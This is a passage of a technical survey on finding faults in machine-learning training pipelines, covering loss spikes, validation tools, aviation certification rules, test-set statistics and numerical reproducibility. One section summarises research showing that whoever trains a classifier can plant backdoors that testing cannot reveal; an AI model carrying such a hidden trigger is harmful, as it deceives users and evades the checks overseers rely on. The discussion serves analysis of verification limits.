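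The most obvious departure from an expected curve is a loss spike, a sudden jump in the loss. According to *COPUS* (2026), a paper on choosing batch sizes during training, Google's engineers saw about 20 spikes while training PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights. Each time, they returned to a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the batch that had triggered it. Meta's engineers handled similar instabilities while training OPT by lowering the learning rate before restarting.

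More recent teams often let a spike pass if the loss soon recovers. *K2-V2* (2025), which describes K2-Horizon's predecessor, distinguishes narrow spikes from wide, "malignant" ones. The engineers continued training through the narrow spikes but rolled the model back after the wide ones. Most of the spikes came in the first 40% of training. The report's loss curve omits the stretches of training discarded in restarts, so a team that used it as a reference would expect a smoother run than K2-V2's developers had.

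A loss spike can occur even when every part of the pipeline works as designed and carries out the intended algorithm. In *COPUS*, many of the spikes followed a planned increase in batch size. The learning rate rose with the batch size, but Adam's running average of squared gradients still reflected the earlier, smaller batches. The updates were too large for a few steps, until the average adjusted.

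A loss spike could do lasting damage to a model even if the training loss recovers. *BioMatrix* (2026), which describes a model of biological sequences and structures, checked for such damage by comparing the loss on held-out data just before and just after each prominent spike. It found no meaningful difference and concluded that the spikes were temporary disturbances, most likely caused by batches with unusually large gradients. The measurements support the conclusion that the spikes did no lasting damage better than they support the proposed cause, which the paper offers as an interpretation.

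By contrast, *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) describes jumps from which the loss never recovered. The run continued without crashing, but the model failed to converge. The jumps appeared with several orderings of the data and never in models with fewer than ten layers, which suggests that skipping a bad batch would not have solved the problem.

*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for spikes that recover quickly, skipping the batches that triggered them and restoring the optimizer's earlier state only delayed the next spikes. The batch set off the spike, but the weights or the optimizer were already in a state that made one likely.

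They then studied a slower failure, which they call a time-bomb spike, and traced it to rounding in the network's output layer. This layer gives every vocabulary entry a score, called a logit, and the network turns the scores into probabilities. Adam can make all the scores drift in the same direction. In exact arithmetic the drift has no effect on the probabilities, since they depend only on the differences between scores. But in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, neighbouring values near 300 are 2 apart. If scores of 2.0 and 2.5 both drift up by 300, the results, 302.0 and 302.5, both round to 302, and the two entries get the same probability.

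In Chen and colleagues' tests on a model with 28 million weights, runs diverged earliest when the output layer used only 16-bit numbers and later when it used a mixture of formats, while training with a 32-bit output layer stayed stable throughout. In another test, two models with 404 million weights had nearly identical losses for most of training, until the one with the higher learning rate began to deteriorate and did not recover. These results show that a run can match its expected curve while the cause of its eventual failure is building up, though the models were too small and some of the learning rates too high, deliberately so, to tell how often large runs fail this way.

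### Accepting a training program because the loss falls

Many developers check only that the loss falls smoothly, a much weaker test than comparing it with a numerical forecast. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AdNanny*, used such a test as part of their evidence that a trainer they wrote at Microsoft worked. They based the trainer on the Megatron framework and used it to adapt DeepSeek-R1, a language model with 671 billion weights, to advertising tasks, splitting the model across 248 GPUs.

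They first checked the forward computation. On three public benchmarks, the model's scores in the new trainer were within one percentage point of its scores in Hugging Face's implementation. They then used both programs to train a different model, Mistral, on an internal advertising task. The losses matched, as did the trained models' scores for how well they ranked examples (96.92 and 96.90). For DeepSeek-R1 itself, the evidence about training was a run with "stable, monotonically decreasing loss with no divergence", as in DeepSeek's own recipes.

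Hu and colleagues say these checks gave them confidence that the way they split the model, converted its checkpoints and ran its optimizer had introduced no hidden faults. The two comparisons support part of that claim. The benchmarks would reveal many mistakes in loading the model, and the Mistral test would reveal many in the ordinary training code. But Mistral has no mixture-of-experts layers, the layers that had needed a new optimizer arrangement to stop training from hanging. Neither comparison tested those layers' gradients and updates, so the falling loss was the main evidence that they were correct.

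The best evidence of how much can go wrong while the loss falls smoothly comes from Plumbline, Amazon's validation system. Wen and colleagues compared individual stages with outside references and also ran what they call convergence checks. They ran each published recipe on a small dataset, then trained for 100 steps on each of three kinds of data: general chat, step-by-step reasoning and questions about long documents. A run passed if, according to its records, it had followed the recipe and trained stably to the end.

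The convergence checks were the first to find 21 of the 61 problems, but only one of those 21 was silent. At least 16 of the 32 silent problems were in runs that passed the checks. The checks were useful for finding crashes, hangs and losses that became NaN, especially when sequences were long, but they were little help in determining whether a stable run was training the right model.

In the clearest case, the code that loaded OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b transposed a weight matrix in each of the model's 32 experts. The matrices were square, so their shapes stayed the same and nothing raised an error. The damaged model started with a loss of 17.08, compared with 1.48 for a correctly loaded one. The loss then fell as training adjusted the damaged model, and the run passed.

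This case is stronger evidence against judging a run by its loss trend than against comparing its loss with a numerical forecast. The convergence checks tested whether the run was stable but did not check the value of the loss. Anyone who knew roughly what the first loss should be would have noticed a value more than eleven times too high. Wen and colleagues record how each run compares with an accepted earlier run of the same recipe, but their system does not yet use the comparison to pass or fail the run.

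Another of their cases shows that such a comparison can make the loss a sensitive measure if the reference is close enough. After GLM-5.3-Flash resumed from a checkpoint, the optimizer's step count had been lost. The loss still looked normal, but it differed by up to 3.7% from that of an uninterrupted run, whereas repeated uninterrupted runs differed by at most 0.02%.

### Judging a curve without its own reference

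Without a correct run of the same program, a team might still recognise faulty training from the general shape of its curves. Jahan (2026), in *Deep4ge*, built a dataset that can be used to test this. It contains 14,227 runs of 59 small programs from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. Of these, 4,382 are runs of the working programs, and 9,845 are runs to which Jahan added a known fault, such as a bad learning rate, the wrong loss function or a missing activation function. For each pass through the training data, the dataset records loss, accuracy and 26 other measurements, including gradient sizes.

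Jahan trained a standard classifier to tell faulty runs from correct ones and tested it on programs it had not seen. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.150 with only the measurements from the end of each run and 0.227 with summaries of the whole run. The history of a run therefore contains information that the final measurements lack, but both scores are low.

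When the fault was in a setting such as the learning rate, the median loss started high but fell to the level of the correct runs within about seven passes through the training data. Faults in the layers, the optimizer or the settings that limit overfitting barely changed the median loss at any point. Yet all of these faults affected accuracy. Jahan had retrained each altered program 15 times and discarded any alteration that did not produce a clear difference in accuracy.

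We can learn little from these results about a forecast for a particular model, because the classifier had no correct run of the program it was judging, whereas Bergsma and colleagues had a smaller Celerity model for comparison. The dataset also contains no transformers, the type of network used in modern language models. Jahan checked that the "correct" programs ran and trained, but not that they did what their programmers intended.

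### Faults that the small runs share

A numerical forecast avoids many of these weaknesses, but its small runs usually come from the same pipeline as the large one. Suppose a fault in the data processing replaces a small share of the target tokens with random ones, and that this raises the final loss by 0.1 at every model size. In the made-up example, the results become:

| Weights | Loss without the fault | Loss with the fault |
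|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 1 billion | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| 8 billion | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 64 billion | 1.85 | 1.95 |

The team sees improvements of 0.6 and 0.3, exactly as before, and forecasts 2.1 − 0.15 = 1.95 for the largest model. The faulty run finishes at 1.95, as forecast. The fitted value of E is 1.8 instead of 1.7, so the team mistakes the effect of the fault for part of the natural unpredictability of language. If an engineer repaired the data processing just before the large run, that run would finish at 1.85 and miss its forecast despite being correct.

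Fitting the curve would hide other faults in other constants. If the data loader discarded half of every batch but still counted the tokens, the data term would grow by a factor of 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. The team would fit B = 1,134 instead of 900, and the forecast would again be accurate. Collapse would not reveal the random tokens or the missing data either, as long as the fault was the same in every run from the first step.

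A team cannot easily avoid this by borrowing another team's forecast. Loss per token depends on the text and the tokeniser, so another team's constants describe a different quantity. Forecasts are most useful for detecting faults that do not affect the small runs. Celerity's kernel fault depended on the micro-batch size and did not affect the 500-million-weight run. A fault in how processors exchange gradients would also not affect small runs on a single processor, but anyone monitoring the large run would notice it only if its effect on the loss exceeded the forecast's uncertainty.

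### A loss over the wrong tokens

A forecast of the loss curve relies on the loss measuring the same thing in every run. A loss mask, which marks the tokens that count towards the loss, can change what the loss measures. In the GLM-5.3-Flash case described earlier, the mask left out the token that ends a reply.

Suppose a reply has 50 tokens, and a faulty mask leaves the last one, which ends the reply, out of the loss. Early in training, the first 49 tokens have a mean loss of 1.0 and the last has a loss of 3.0. The correct loss is (49 × 1.0 + 3.0)/50 = 1.04, but the faulty mask gives 1.00, so the faulty run looks slightly better. Later, the first 49 tokens might have a mean loss of 0.9 in both runs, while the correctly trained model has learned when to stop and has a loss of 0.1 on the last token. The correct loss is then (49 × 0.9 + 0.1)/50 = 0.884, and the faulty mask gives 0.9. The faulty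 run is only 0.016 above the correct curve, even though its model has not learned to end its replies.

A very precise forecast made with the correct mask might reveal that gap. If the small runs also used the faulty mask, the forecast would be 0.9 and the large run would match it. The arithmetic would be right in every run, since 0.9 is the true mean over the tokens the mask selected.

Wen and colleagues found 11 silent token and mask problems by checking the data. In these cases, the models kept learning from the rest of each conversation, and the loss fell as usual. A team without that check might discover a missing end-of-reply token only when its finished model kept writing past the end of a reply.

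## Errors as faults in the trained model's behaviour

A chatbot that keeps writing after its reply should have ended is faulty, even if its loss curve looked normal. Users see a model's answers, not its gradients or loss, so the last candidate reference point is the behaviour that the developers wanted. On this view, a pipeline has an error if and only if its model behaves badly.

Aviation's rules for software tools support this view. The Forum for Aeronautical Software says that even a tool that could insert an error into airborne software doesn't have to be qualified as trustworthy if engineers verify its output independently of the tool. The Forum's list of such outputs includes source code, machine code and parameter data, meaning values that change how a program behaves without changing its instructions. A set of weights seems to count as parameter data. If engineers could verify the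 trained model, they would not have to decide whether the pipeline had averaged its losses correctly, just as they don't have to qualify a compiler when they test the software it produces.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) restated the rule in a September 2026 paper for regulators in Asia and the Pacific. The agency says that AI-based tools may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies their outputs, but that tools relied on without such verification need qualification to a level that matches the risk.

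Testing behaviour can also expose faults that nobody anticipated. Invariants and a loss forecast could both have missed the wrong conversation template in Tran and Dang's experiment. But an engineer who talked to the finished model through its official template might notice odd replies without having thought about templates.

### Malfunction and insufficiency

ISO's *Road vehicles* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) adapts two older standards to AI systems, ISO 26262 for risks from malfunctioning behaviour and ISO 21448 for risks from functional insufficiencies. A functional insufficiency is a gap in the specification or a limit on performance, so it can cause harm even when every part works as designed.

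Suppose a car's camera system misses a pedestrian. If a memory fault altered one of the network's weights during the drive, the system malfunctioned. If the hardware and software worked but the network had been trained on too few images of people at night, the system was insufficient.

A badly trained model can be a case of insufficiency or the result of a malfunction. Two networks might miss the same pedestrians for different reasons. One team collected few night images, while the other collected plenty but lost most of them to a fault in its data loader. The first network looks like a clear case of insufficiency. In the second case, a development tool malfunctioned and put an error into the product, which ISO 26262's clause on software tools is meant to prevent. Yet both cars carry out their networks' calculations correctly, and no test of the cars could distinguish the two cases.

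ISO/PAS 8800 covers both, since it proposes a causal model of where insufficiencies come from and has a separate clause on development tools. But an engineer still has to find the cause to choose a remedy. The first team needs more night images, but if the second team collected more, its loader would discard most of those too.

### EASA's learning assurance

EASA set out what verifying a trained model would involve, a process it calls learning assurance, in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. It wants assurance that the system behaves as intended at an adequate level of performance, and that the model is robust and generalises to inputs it did not train on.

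Ordinary aviation development follows a V shape, in which engineers work down from requirements to code and then back up through tests. EASA's process is W-shaped because engineers verify the trained model before they build the version that will run on the aircraft, and then verify that version too.

The company seeking approval first defines the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the model has to work. For a system that finds runways in camera images, these might include altitude, time of day and blur from vibration. The company then has to show that its data cover the domain. EASA suggests one way to do this, which is to divide each condition into intervals, so that the domain is split into cells, and count the examples in each cell. Five conditions with ten intervals each give 100,000 cells, so a test set of 10,000 images would leave at least 90,000 empty. Coarser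 intervals would leave fewer cells empty, but each cell would combine conditions in which the model might behave differently. EASA says that judging completeness will usually take extensive expert work.

For safety-related uses, the test set must share no examples with the data engineers used to train the model or choose between candidate models. If disappointing test results lead them to change the data or settings and retrain, they may need a new test set, because they have now used the old one to make a choice.

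EASA also asks for a generalisation bound, a limit on how much higher the model's error rate could be in operation than it was in development. One formula in the concept paper is

G < √((d log(2n/d) + log(1/δ)) / n),

where G is the gap between the two error rates, n is the number of training examples and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The VC dimension, d, measures how complicated a pattern the chosen type of model can fit. If d is one million and δ is 0.05, holding the gap to one percentage point takes about 124 billion training examples. EASA concedes that bounds of this kind are often too loose to be useful for large models unless the company has an unreasonable amount of data.

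A separate test set gives a much tighter bound, because the model was not fitted to it. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 15,000 independent test examples are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the true error rate is at most one percentage point above the measured one, whatever the model's size. EASA mentions bounds from the testing phase as an alternative for now, but they require the company to have a large test set in addition to its training data.

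Learning assurance still covers training, however. The company has to record the training curves, provide evidence that the training process is reproducible, and "document the credit sought from the training environment and qualify the environment accordingly". Credit here means required work that the regulator accepts as done because a trusted tool did it. A company that claimed to have verified its model completely could presumably choose not to seek credit from the training environment, and would then have little to do under this objective. Whether the pipeline needs qualification would therefore depend on whether tests can verify a network completely.

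### Why testing the model may not be enough

Besides checking that software passes its tests, engineers verifying it under DO-178C trace requirements to the code that implements them, so that they can find code that no requirement calls for. For more critical software, they also measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests execute.

Tracing requirements to code and measuring code coverage do not work well on a neural network. No requirement corresponds to any particular weight. High coverage is easy to achieve but means little, because every input passes through nearly the same multiplications and additions. Classifying a single photograph may execute almost all the code in an image classifier without showing how it would classify any other photograph.

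Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, describe fundamental incompatibilities of this kind between machine learning and traditional design assurance. Dmitriev, Kaakai and colleagues (2023), in *Tool Qualification Aspects in ML-Based Airborne Systems Development*, single out traceability and coverage and propose tool qualification to make up for some of the known gaps. They review the tool classifications in DO-330 and in DO-200B, a standard for processing aeronautical data, and propose extending the qualification criteria to the tools that manage data and train models.

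This is consistent with the rule about verified output. If tests cannot verify a network completely, the exemption does not apply, and some of the confidence has to come from how the pipeline produced the weights. But to qualify a training tool, engineers need a statement of what the tool should do. A description of good behaviour in the finished model does not provide this, so they would again need the intended algorithm.

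Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, also argue that machine-learning systems need thorough certification of their development activities. They score development, verification, quality assurance and configuration management separately, then combine the scores into a weighted average out of 100. They tested this on a network that identifies military and civilian vehicles from the air. The network met its accuracy requirements, apart from some imbalance between classes, but did worse when the images were noisy or conditions changed.

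A system with a weak development process can still get a high average score. With equal weights, three scores of 100 and a development score of 40 would average 85, which is "Strong Assurance" on Sridhar and colleagues' scale. They adjust the weights to suit the system, which could reduce the problem but would not remove it unless development also had its own minimum score.

Regulators and standards bodies are still working on the rules. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more advanced automation. EASA has also proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act. ED-324, an aviation standard for machine learning, is a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, according to EUROCAE's *WG 114* page. The closest to a direct treatment of the tool question may come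 from outside aviation. The draft standard ISO 22440 has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026), a presentation from ELISA, a project on Linux in safety-critical systems.

### The arithmetic of a larger test set

Guo suggests that a company can avoid qualifying its training tool by testing with far more than 500 images, because a larger test set is more likely to reveal an error. The increase in likelihood depends on how often the network fails.

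Suppose a network gets a fraction p of images wrong. The probability that it gets n independent test images all right is (1 − p)^n. For the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, we look for the value of p at which this probability drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

When n is large, the answer is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The table also gives the chance that the test set would reveal a fault that makes the network fail on one image in 5,000.

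| Test images | Upper bound on the failure rate if all are correct | Chance of revealing a 1-in-5,000 failure |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 86% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | Almost 100% |

So Guo is right that a much larger test set detects more. Whether it detects enough depends on how the company will use the network. Suppose 10,000 cars each pass 20 traffic lights a day. A failure rate of 0.03% would mean 60 misread lights a day, and a perfect score on 10,000 images cannot rule that rate out with 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a billion, the company would need three billion images without a failure.

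The bound also depends on two assumptions that are easy to violate. The test images must be independent of one another, and 10,000 consecutive frames from one drive are not. They must also come from the same mixture of conditions that the cars will drive in. If only 20 of the 10,000 images show snow, a perfect score bounds the failure rate in snow at 14%, not 0.03%.

The testers also have to recognise a failure. If labellers follow instructions to mark a flashing amber light as "off" in both the training and test images, a network that has learned this mistake will pass the test.

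Finally, the company has to settle on the network before testing it. A network with a true failure rate of 0.6% has about a 5% chance of getting all 500 images right. If the company tests 20 such networks whose failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 64%. Choosing that one and quoting the 0.6% bound as if it were the only candidate would overstate the evidence. To address this problem, EASA advises replacing a test set after using it to make choices.

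### Models that score alike and behave differently

Even an accurate estimate of the failure rate applies only to inputs like those in the test set. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a pipeline underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source but behave differently in use. In one experiment they trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. The classifiers' accuracy was almost the same on ordinary test images but varied much more on images with artificial distortions, such as pixelation.

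In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) trained 100 copies of one language model, with different seeds, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. The researchers then tested them on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence does not follow from the first. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

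Later work suggests that seeds do not always matter so much. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 training runs of language models with up to 410 million weights, ten for each of five sizes, and found that training was generally highly consistent across seeds, with a few outliers. This does not rule out differences like those in the sentence task, which showed up only when researchers tested for a specific mistake.

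The runs that scored 0% on reversed sentences used the same code, data and settings as the better runs, and every step followed the recipe. If correct answers on these sentences are part of the desired behaviour, then defining pipeline errors by behaviour implies that the pipeline erred in those runs. It seems more accurate to say that the recipe left this behaviour to chance.

A defender could reasonably add reversed sentences to the test set and reject any model that fails them as faulty. But someone would have to think of that requirement first, and testing behaviour was attractive partly because it seemed able to catch problems that nobody had thought of.

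### Behaviour that tests cannot find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a classifier can implant hidden behaviour that no feasible amount of testing will reveal. A tester who can only submit inputs and read the answers cannot find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, although someone with a secret key can easily produce one. For some simpler kinds of model, the paper proves a version of this result that holds even if the tester can read the weights.

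The 3/n bound is consistent with the theorem because it applies only to inputs drawn at random from ordinary use, where the hidden behaviour almost never appears. An attacker with the key chooses the inputs, so the failure rate in ordinary use does not limit the harm.

The theorem concerns a deliberate attack, so it is poor evidence about accidents. It gives no reason to think that the effects of a wrong divisor or a faulty processor would be just as undetectable in testing. It does limit the rule about verified output, because a buyer who distrusts whoever ran the pipeline cannot resolve that distrust by testing the model's answers, however many tests they run.

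### Models with no complete specification of behaviour

EASA's process begins with a list of the conditions in which a model has to work. Engineers can at least attempt such a list for a runway detector, but a general-purpose chatbot may receive any text, in many languages and for purposes its developers never considered. Its developers have no set of intervals to divide and no fixed mixture of inputs from which to draw a random test set, so even the 3/n bound does not apply to a well-defined failure rate.

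Guo observes that in machine learning, data often take the place of written requirements. If the test set serves as the specification, the desired behaviour on any other input is whatever people later decide it should have been. Some developers also publish documents that describe how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. These can show that certain answers are wrong, such as one that deceives the user about a fact. They leave many others open, and two careful readers may disagree about whether a reply follows the document.

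People can recognise bad behaviour without a complete specification. For example, everyone would agree that a model that cannot stop writing is faulty. As with invariants, a clear violation is good evidence of a fault in the model, but even a long list of acceptable answers leaves the rest of its behaviour unverified.

### Tracing bad behaviour to the pipeline

A faulty model does not prove that the pipeline is faulty. Suppose a traffic-light classifier gets 98% of 10,000 test images right when the company had hoped for 99%. The shortfall is clear, since the classifier made 200 mistakes and 99% accuracy would allow only 100. But the test does not show whether a correct pipeline would have reached 99% with the same data and network design. A poor learning rate, blurred images or a missing gradient update could each produce the same score.

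The cause of the classifier's poor performance does not affect the decision to reject it, but it does affect nearly every later decision. An engineer who suspects the pipeline could repair it, retrain and compare the scores, but would first have to find a fault. To recognise a missing update as a fault, the engineer has to know from the intended algorithm or a second implementation that the update should have happened.

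Testing also has to begin again with every new set of weights. Guo expects carmakers to update their models far more often than conventional software, because improved models become available every few months. Users of a qualified tool don't have to check everything it produces. A carmaker that instead verifies the output of an unqualified tool has to repeat the full test for every update, and has to collect new images if its engineers have used the old ones to choose between models.

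## When a numerical difference counts as an error

An engineer who suspects that a pipeline has skipped an update can recompute the training step in a second program and compare the numbers. The results often differ even when both programs are correct, so the engineer has to decide how large a difference counts as an error. One approach is to set a tolerance at the largest difference that rounding could explain. Another is to remove the legitimate sources of variation, so that even a one-bit difference indicates an error.

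### Why correct runs differ

A processor stores each number in a fixed number of bits and has to round most results. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the numbers it can store near 100,000,000 are 8 apart. If a program adds 1 to 100,000,000, the sum rounds back to 100,000,000, and subtracting 100,000,000 leaves 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1, although the order would make no difference in ordinary algebra.

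A GPU divides a long sum among many small processors working in parallel. In some kernels, each processor adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, using an instruction called an atomic add. This keeps the processors from overwriting one another's additions but does not fix their order. Because rounding depends on that order, the same sum can give different results in two runs on the same GPU. Some kernels also add in a different order when the batch size changes.

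These differences can grow because each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced. According to Wen and colleagues, Pham and colleagues found in 2020 that identical training runs with fixed random seeds differed in accuracy by up to 2.9 percentage points. In recent measurements on language models, the differences look much smaller when runs are compared by loss, as with the 0.02% mentioned earlier for GLM-5.3-Flash.

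The loss averages over so many tokens that it hides most of the variation. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared the logits, or scores for possible next tokens, that trained models produced when given the same prompts alone and in batches of various sizes, using vLLM's default settings. For Llama 3.1 8B, the logits were identical to the last bit in 177 of 296 comparisons, and for Gemma 3 4B in only 70. These tests did not involve training, but training also relies on kernels whose order of addition can vary.

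### Setting a tolerance

Developers often choose a tolerance from experience. According to Wen and colleagues, the verification procedure for Megatron-Bridge, an NVIDIA library, requires a resumed run to stay within 1% of an uninterrupted one. This check would have detected GLM-5.3-Flash's lost step count, but not a fault that changed the loss by 0.5%, even though that change is 25 times the variation between repeated runs.

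A suitable tolerance also depends on which number the engineer compares. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpGuard* that a difference of 0.0001 may be acceptable in the logits but a sign of a serious bug in the loss.

*TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses measurement instead of experience to judge numerical differences. The system looks for bugs in distributed training by comparing it with a trusted program on one GPU. It first runs the trusted program twice, the second time with random changes to the inputs of about machine epsilon, the relative rounding error of the number format. Comparing the two runs shows how much changes of that size alone affect each layer's results.

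TTrace then runs one step of the distributed program, reassembles the arrays split across the GPUs, and compares them with the trusted program's arrays. Suppose the small changes to the inputs moved one layer's output by 1%. A 1.2% difference between the two programs' outputs for that layer could plausibly come from rounding, but a 40% difference probably means the distributed program has a bug.

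A single threshold for the whole model would not work as well, because rounding errors accumulate from layer to layer. Jiang, Fu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the expected relative difference in a network's output grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. Their bound for gradients contains a factor C raised to the number of layers that the backward pass has crossed, where C is a constant close to 1. Over 100 layers, a C of 1.01 multiplies the bound by 2.7, while a C of 1.1 multiplies it by nearly 14,000. They measured models with up to 128 layers and found that errors stayed within a small multiple of machine epsilon.

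TTrace detected all 11 known bugs reproduced from NVIDIA's training libraries and found 3 new ones, which NVIDIA confirmed. One known bug occurred when GPUs shared the table of numbers that represent tokens, and it selected the wrong numbers for some tokens. TTrace found this bug in 54 seconds, while the loss took more than 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to differ by 3% from that of a correct run.

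In the two cases whose errors Jiang, Fu and colleagues plot, the bugs caused differences of around 100 times machine epsilon. Machine epsilon in bfloat16 is 0.4% or 0.8%, depending on the convention, so the affected arrays were wrong by roughly 40% to 80%, and almost any sensible threshold would have caught the bugs. We can learn little from the plots about a bug that changes a gradient by 2%. Wen and colleagues list TTrace as an earlier version of nnTrace, a 2026 system that also compares one distributed step with a trusted run.

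### Plumbline's bound and the faults below it

For each group of weights, such as those in attention, Plumbline's gradient check computes the relative error

s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖,

where g is the gradient from the framework under test, g_ref is the gradient from the 32-bit reference, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. If the framework gives every weight in a group eight times its proper gradient, as the double all-reduce did to some weights in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, s is 7.

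Rounding makes s greater than zero even in a correct run, so Wen and colleagues measure two noise floors. The run-to-run floor, F₁, is the relative difference between two runs of the unchanged recipe. The precision floor, F₂, is the relative difference between the reference in bf16 and the reference in 32 bits. A group fails if

s > 4 × max(F₁, F₂).

If F₁ is 0.2% and F₂ is 1%, for example, the group fails when its gradient differs from the reference by more than 4%.

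Wen and colleagues tested this bound with three models on three frameworks. In runs with no known defect, the unchanged recipe's error was at most 3.44 times the larger floor. In steps that had a known defect and failed the check, the error was at least 4.35 times the floor. The bound of 4 lies between these figures, but 4.35 is only 26% larger than 3.44, so a new model with slightly more rounding error than those tested could fail without having a defect.

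The figure of 4.35 also leaves out any defect that passed. A step fails only if its error is more than 4 times the floor, so a defect with an error of three times the floor would have passed and could not have lowered the figure. The calibration therefore shows that the bound was somewhat above the errors in the correct runs examined, but not that errors from defects and errors from rounding fall into separate ranges.

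A fault that passes is easy to construct. Suppose a group has a million weights with gradients of equal size, and the framework loses 400 of those gradients. The relative error is the square root of 400/1,000,000, or 2%, so the group passes with a noise floor of 1%. Ignoring rounding, the framework could lose up to 1,600 gradients before the error exceeded 4%.

Anyone who knew about the 400 lost gradients would call them an error, even though they fall below the bound of 1,600, because the intended algorithm updates every weight. The bound marks what the check can distinguish from noise, so a fault below it is an undetected error rather than an acceptable difference. The fixed rule lets Wen and colleagues judge every framework in the same way, but a pass means only that rounding could explain a difference of that size.

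A fault can also raise the noise floor. Suppose a kernel occasionally corrupts a few numbers depending on which processor finishes first. Two runs of the unchanged recipe would differ more than they should, so F₁ would increase and the bound would become more lenient.

### Requiring identical bits

Zhou and colleagues describe a timing fault of this kind that ByteDance encountered while training a model of images and text on about a thousand GPUs. After more than 3,000 steps, the size of the gradient triggered an alert. Expert developers spent five days rerunning the job with different settings and kernels without finding the cause, which was a race between operations in the kernel that computes gradients for the numbers representing each token. The race corrupted a few rows of the kernel's output when certain rare patterns of tokens appeared.

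When Zhou and colleagues compared the job with a correct run, the losses were identical at step 3,080 and differed by 0.00001 at step 3,081. The loss was between 4 and 5, so the difference was about 0.0002%. That is roughly a hundredth of the variation that Wen and colleagues measured between repeated runs of their model, so the difference would have fallen within a tolerance based on ordinary variation of that size.

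OpGuard, built by Zhou and colleagues, requires results to match bit for bit. It records a short fingerprint of the arrays entering and leaving operations such as attention and normalization, compares the fingerprints with those of a reference run, and reports the first operation where they differ. Before the comparison, engineers fix the random seeds, data order, choice of library kernels and pattern of communication between GPUs. Zhou and colleagues treat any remaining variation as a sign of a bug. OpGuard had helped diagnose 20 production problems at ByteDance by the time they published.

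Someone still has to investigate each mismatch, because a harmless kernel that adds numbers in an unpredictable order would also produce one. Zhou and colleagues consider it too costly, and perhaps infeasible, to make a whole production system deterministic, so that the same computation always gives the same bits.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on its models of that name, describes how the company made its training kernels reproducible. It traces most of the variation to the order in which processors add gradients. In an ordinary attention kernel, processors add their gradients to a shared total in whatever order they finish. DeepSeek gives each processor its own storage and then adds the stored values in a fixed order. It does something similar when GPUs return results from the experts in a mixture-of-experts layer. The kernels also give each token the same output, bit for bit,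 wherever it appears in a batch.

DeepSeek had to give up some speed to do this, then tried to recover it. When batches are small, a kernel can save time by splitting a long sum across processors, a technique called split-k. DeepSeek abandoned split-k in most cases and replaced NVIDIA's standard library for matrix multiplication. The report describes the overhead as minimal and says the new multiplication code matches or beats ordinary split-k in most major scenarios, but its description of the kernels gives no figure for the overhead.

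Other estimates are higher. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), rewriting kernels so that batch size does not affect the order of addition reduces matrix-multiplication speed by about 20%. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the overhead of an early set of such kernels, from Thinking Machines Lab, at about 61.5%. Both figures are for running trained models, so the overhead during training may differ.

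A deterministic pipeline makes faults easier to find, because an engineer can repeat a suspicious step and see whether the result changes, but the result can still be wrong. In 32-bit floating point, a program that adds 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracts 100,000,000 returns 0 every time, although the exact answer is 1. Qin and colleagues note that a language model in use can likewise satisfy their definition of determinism and still produce the wrong logits.

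A mismatch does not always reveal an error, either. PyTorch's deterministic mode guarantees repeatable results only within one release on one platform, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*. If a library upgrade changes the order in which a kernel adds numbers, most of the later bits may change even though both versions are correct. If every difference counted as an error, one of these versions would have to be considered wrong.

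Engineers can also wrongly think they have removed the variation. Qin and colleagues tested four configurations of vLLM and another program, SGLang, in modes intended to give repeatable results. With Gemma 3 4B, all four still produced different logits when the researchers changed the batch, divided the prompt differently or reused earlier computations. Identical bits are therefore a suitable standard only when both runs should perform the same operations in the same order and someone has checked that they do.

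### Silent data corruption

The clearest numerical errors come from faulty chips. The IEEE 754 standard specifies what a processor should return when it adds or multiplies two numbers under a given rounding rule, even though nobody can specify the right weights for a network. If a chip returns anything else, that is an error, whatever its effect on the model. Engineers call it silent data corruption when the chip doesn't report the error.

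Silent data corruption happens often enough to matter in large training runs. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites Meta's report that it caused six unplanned interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, and Google's estimate of one such event every week or two while it trained Gemini.

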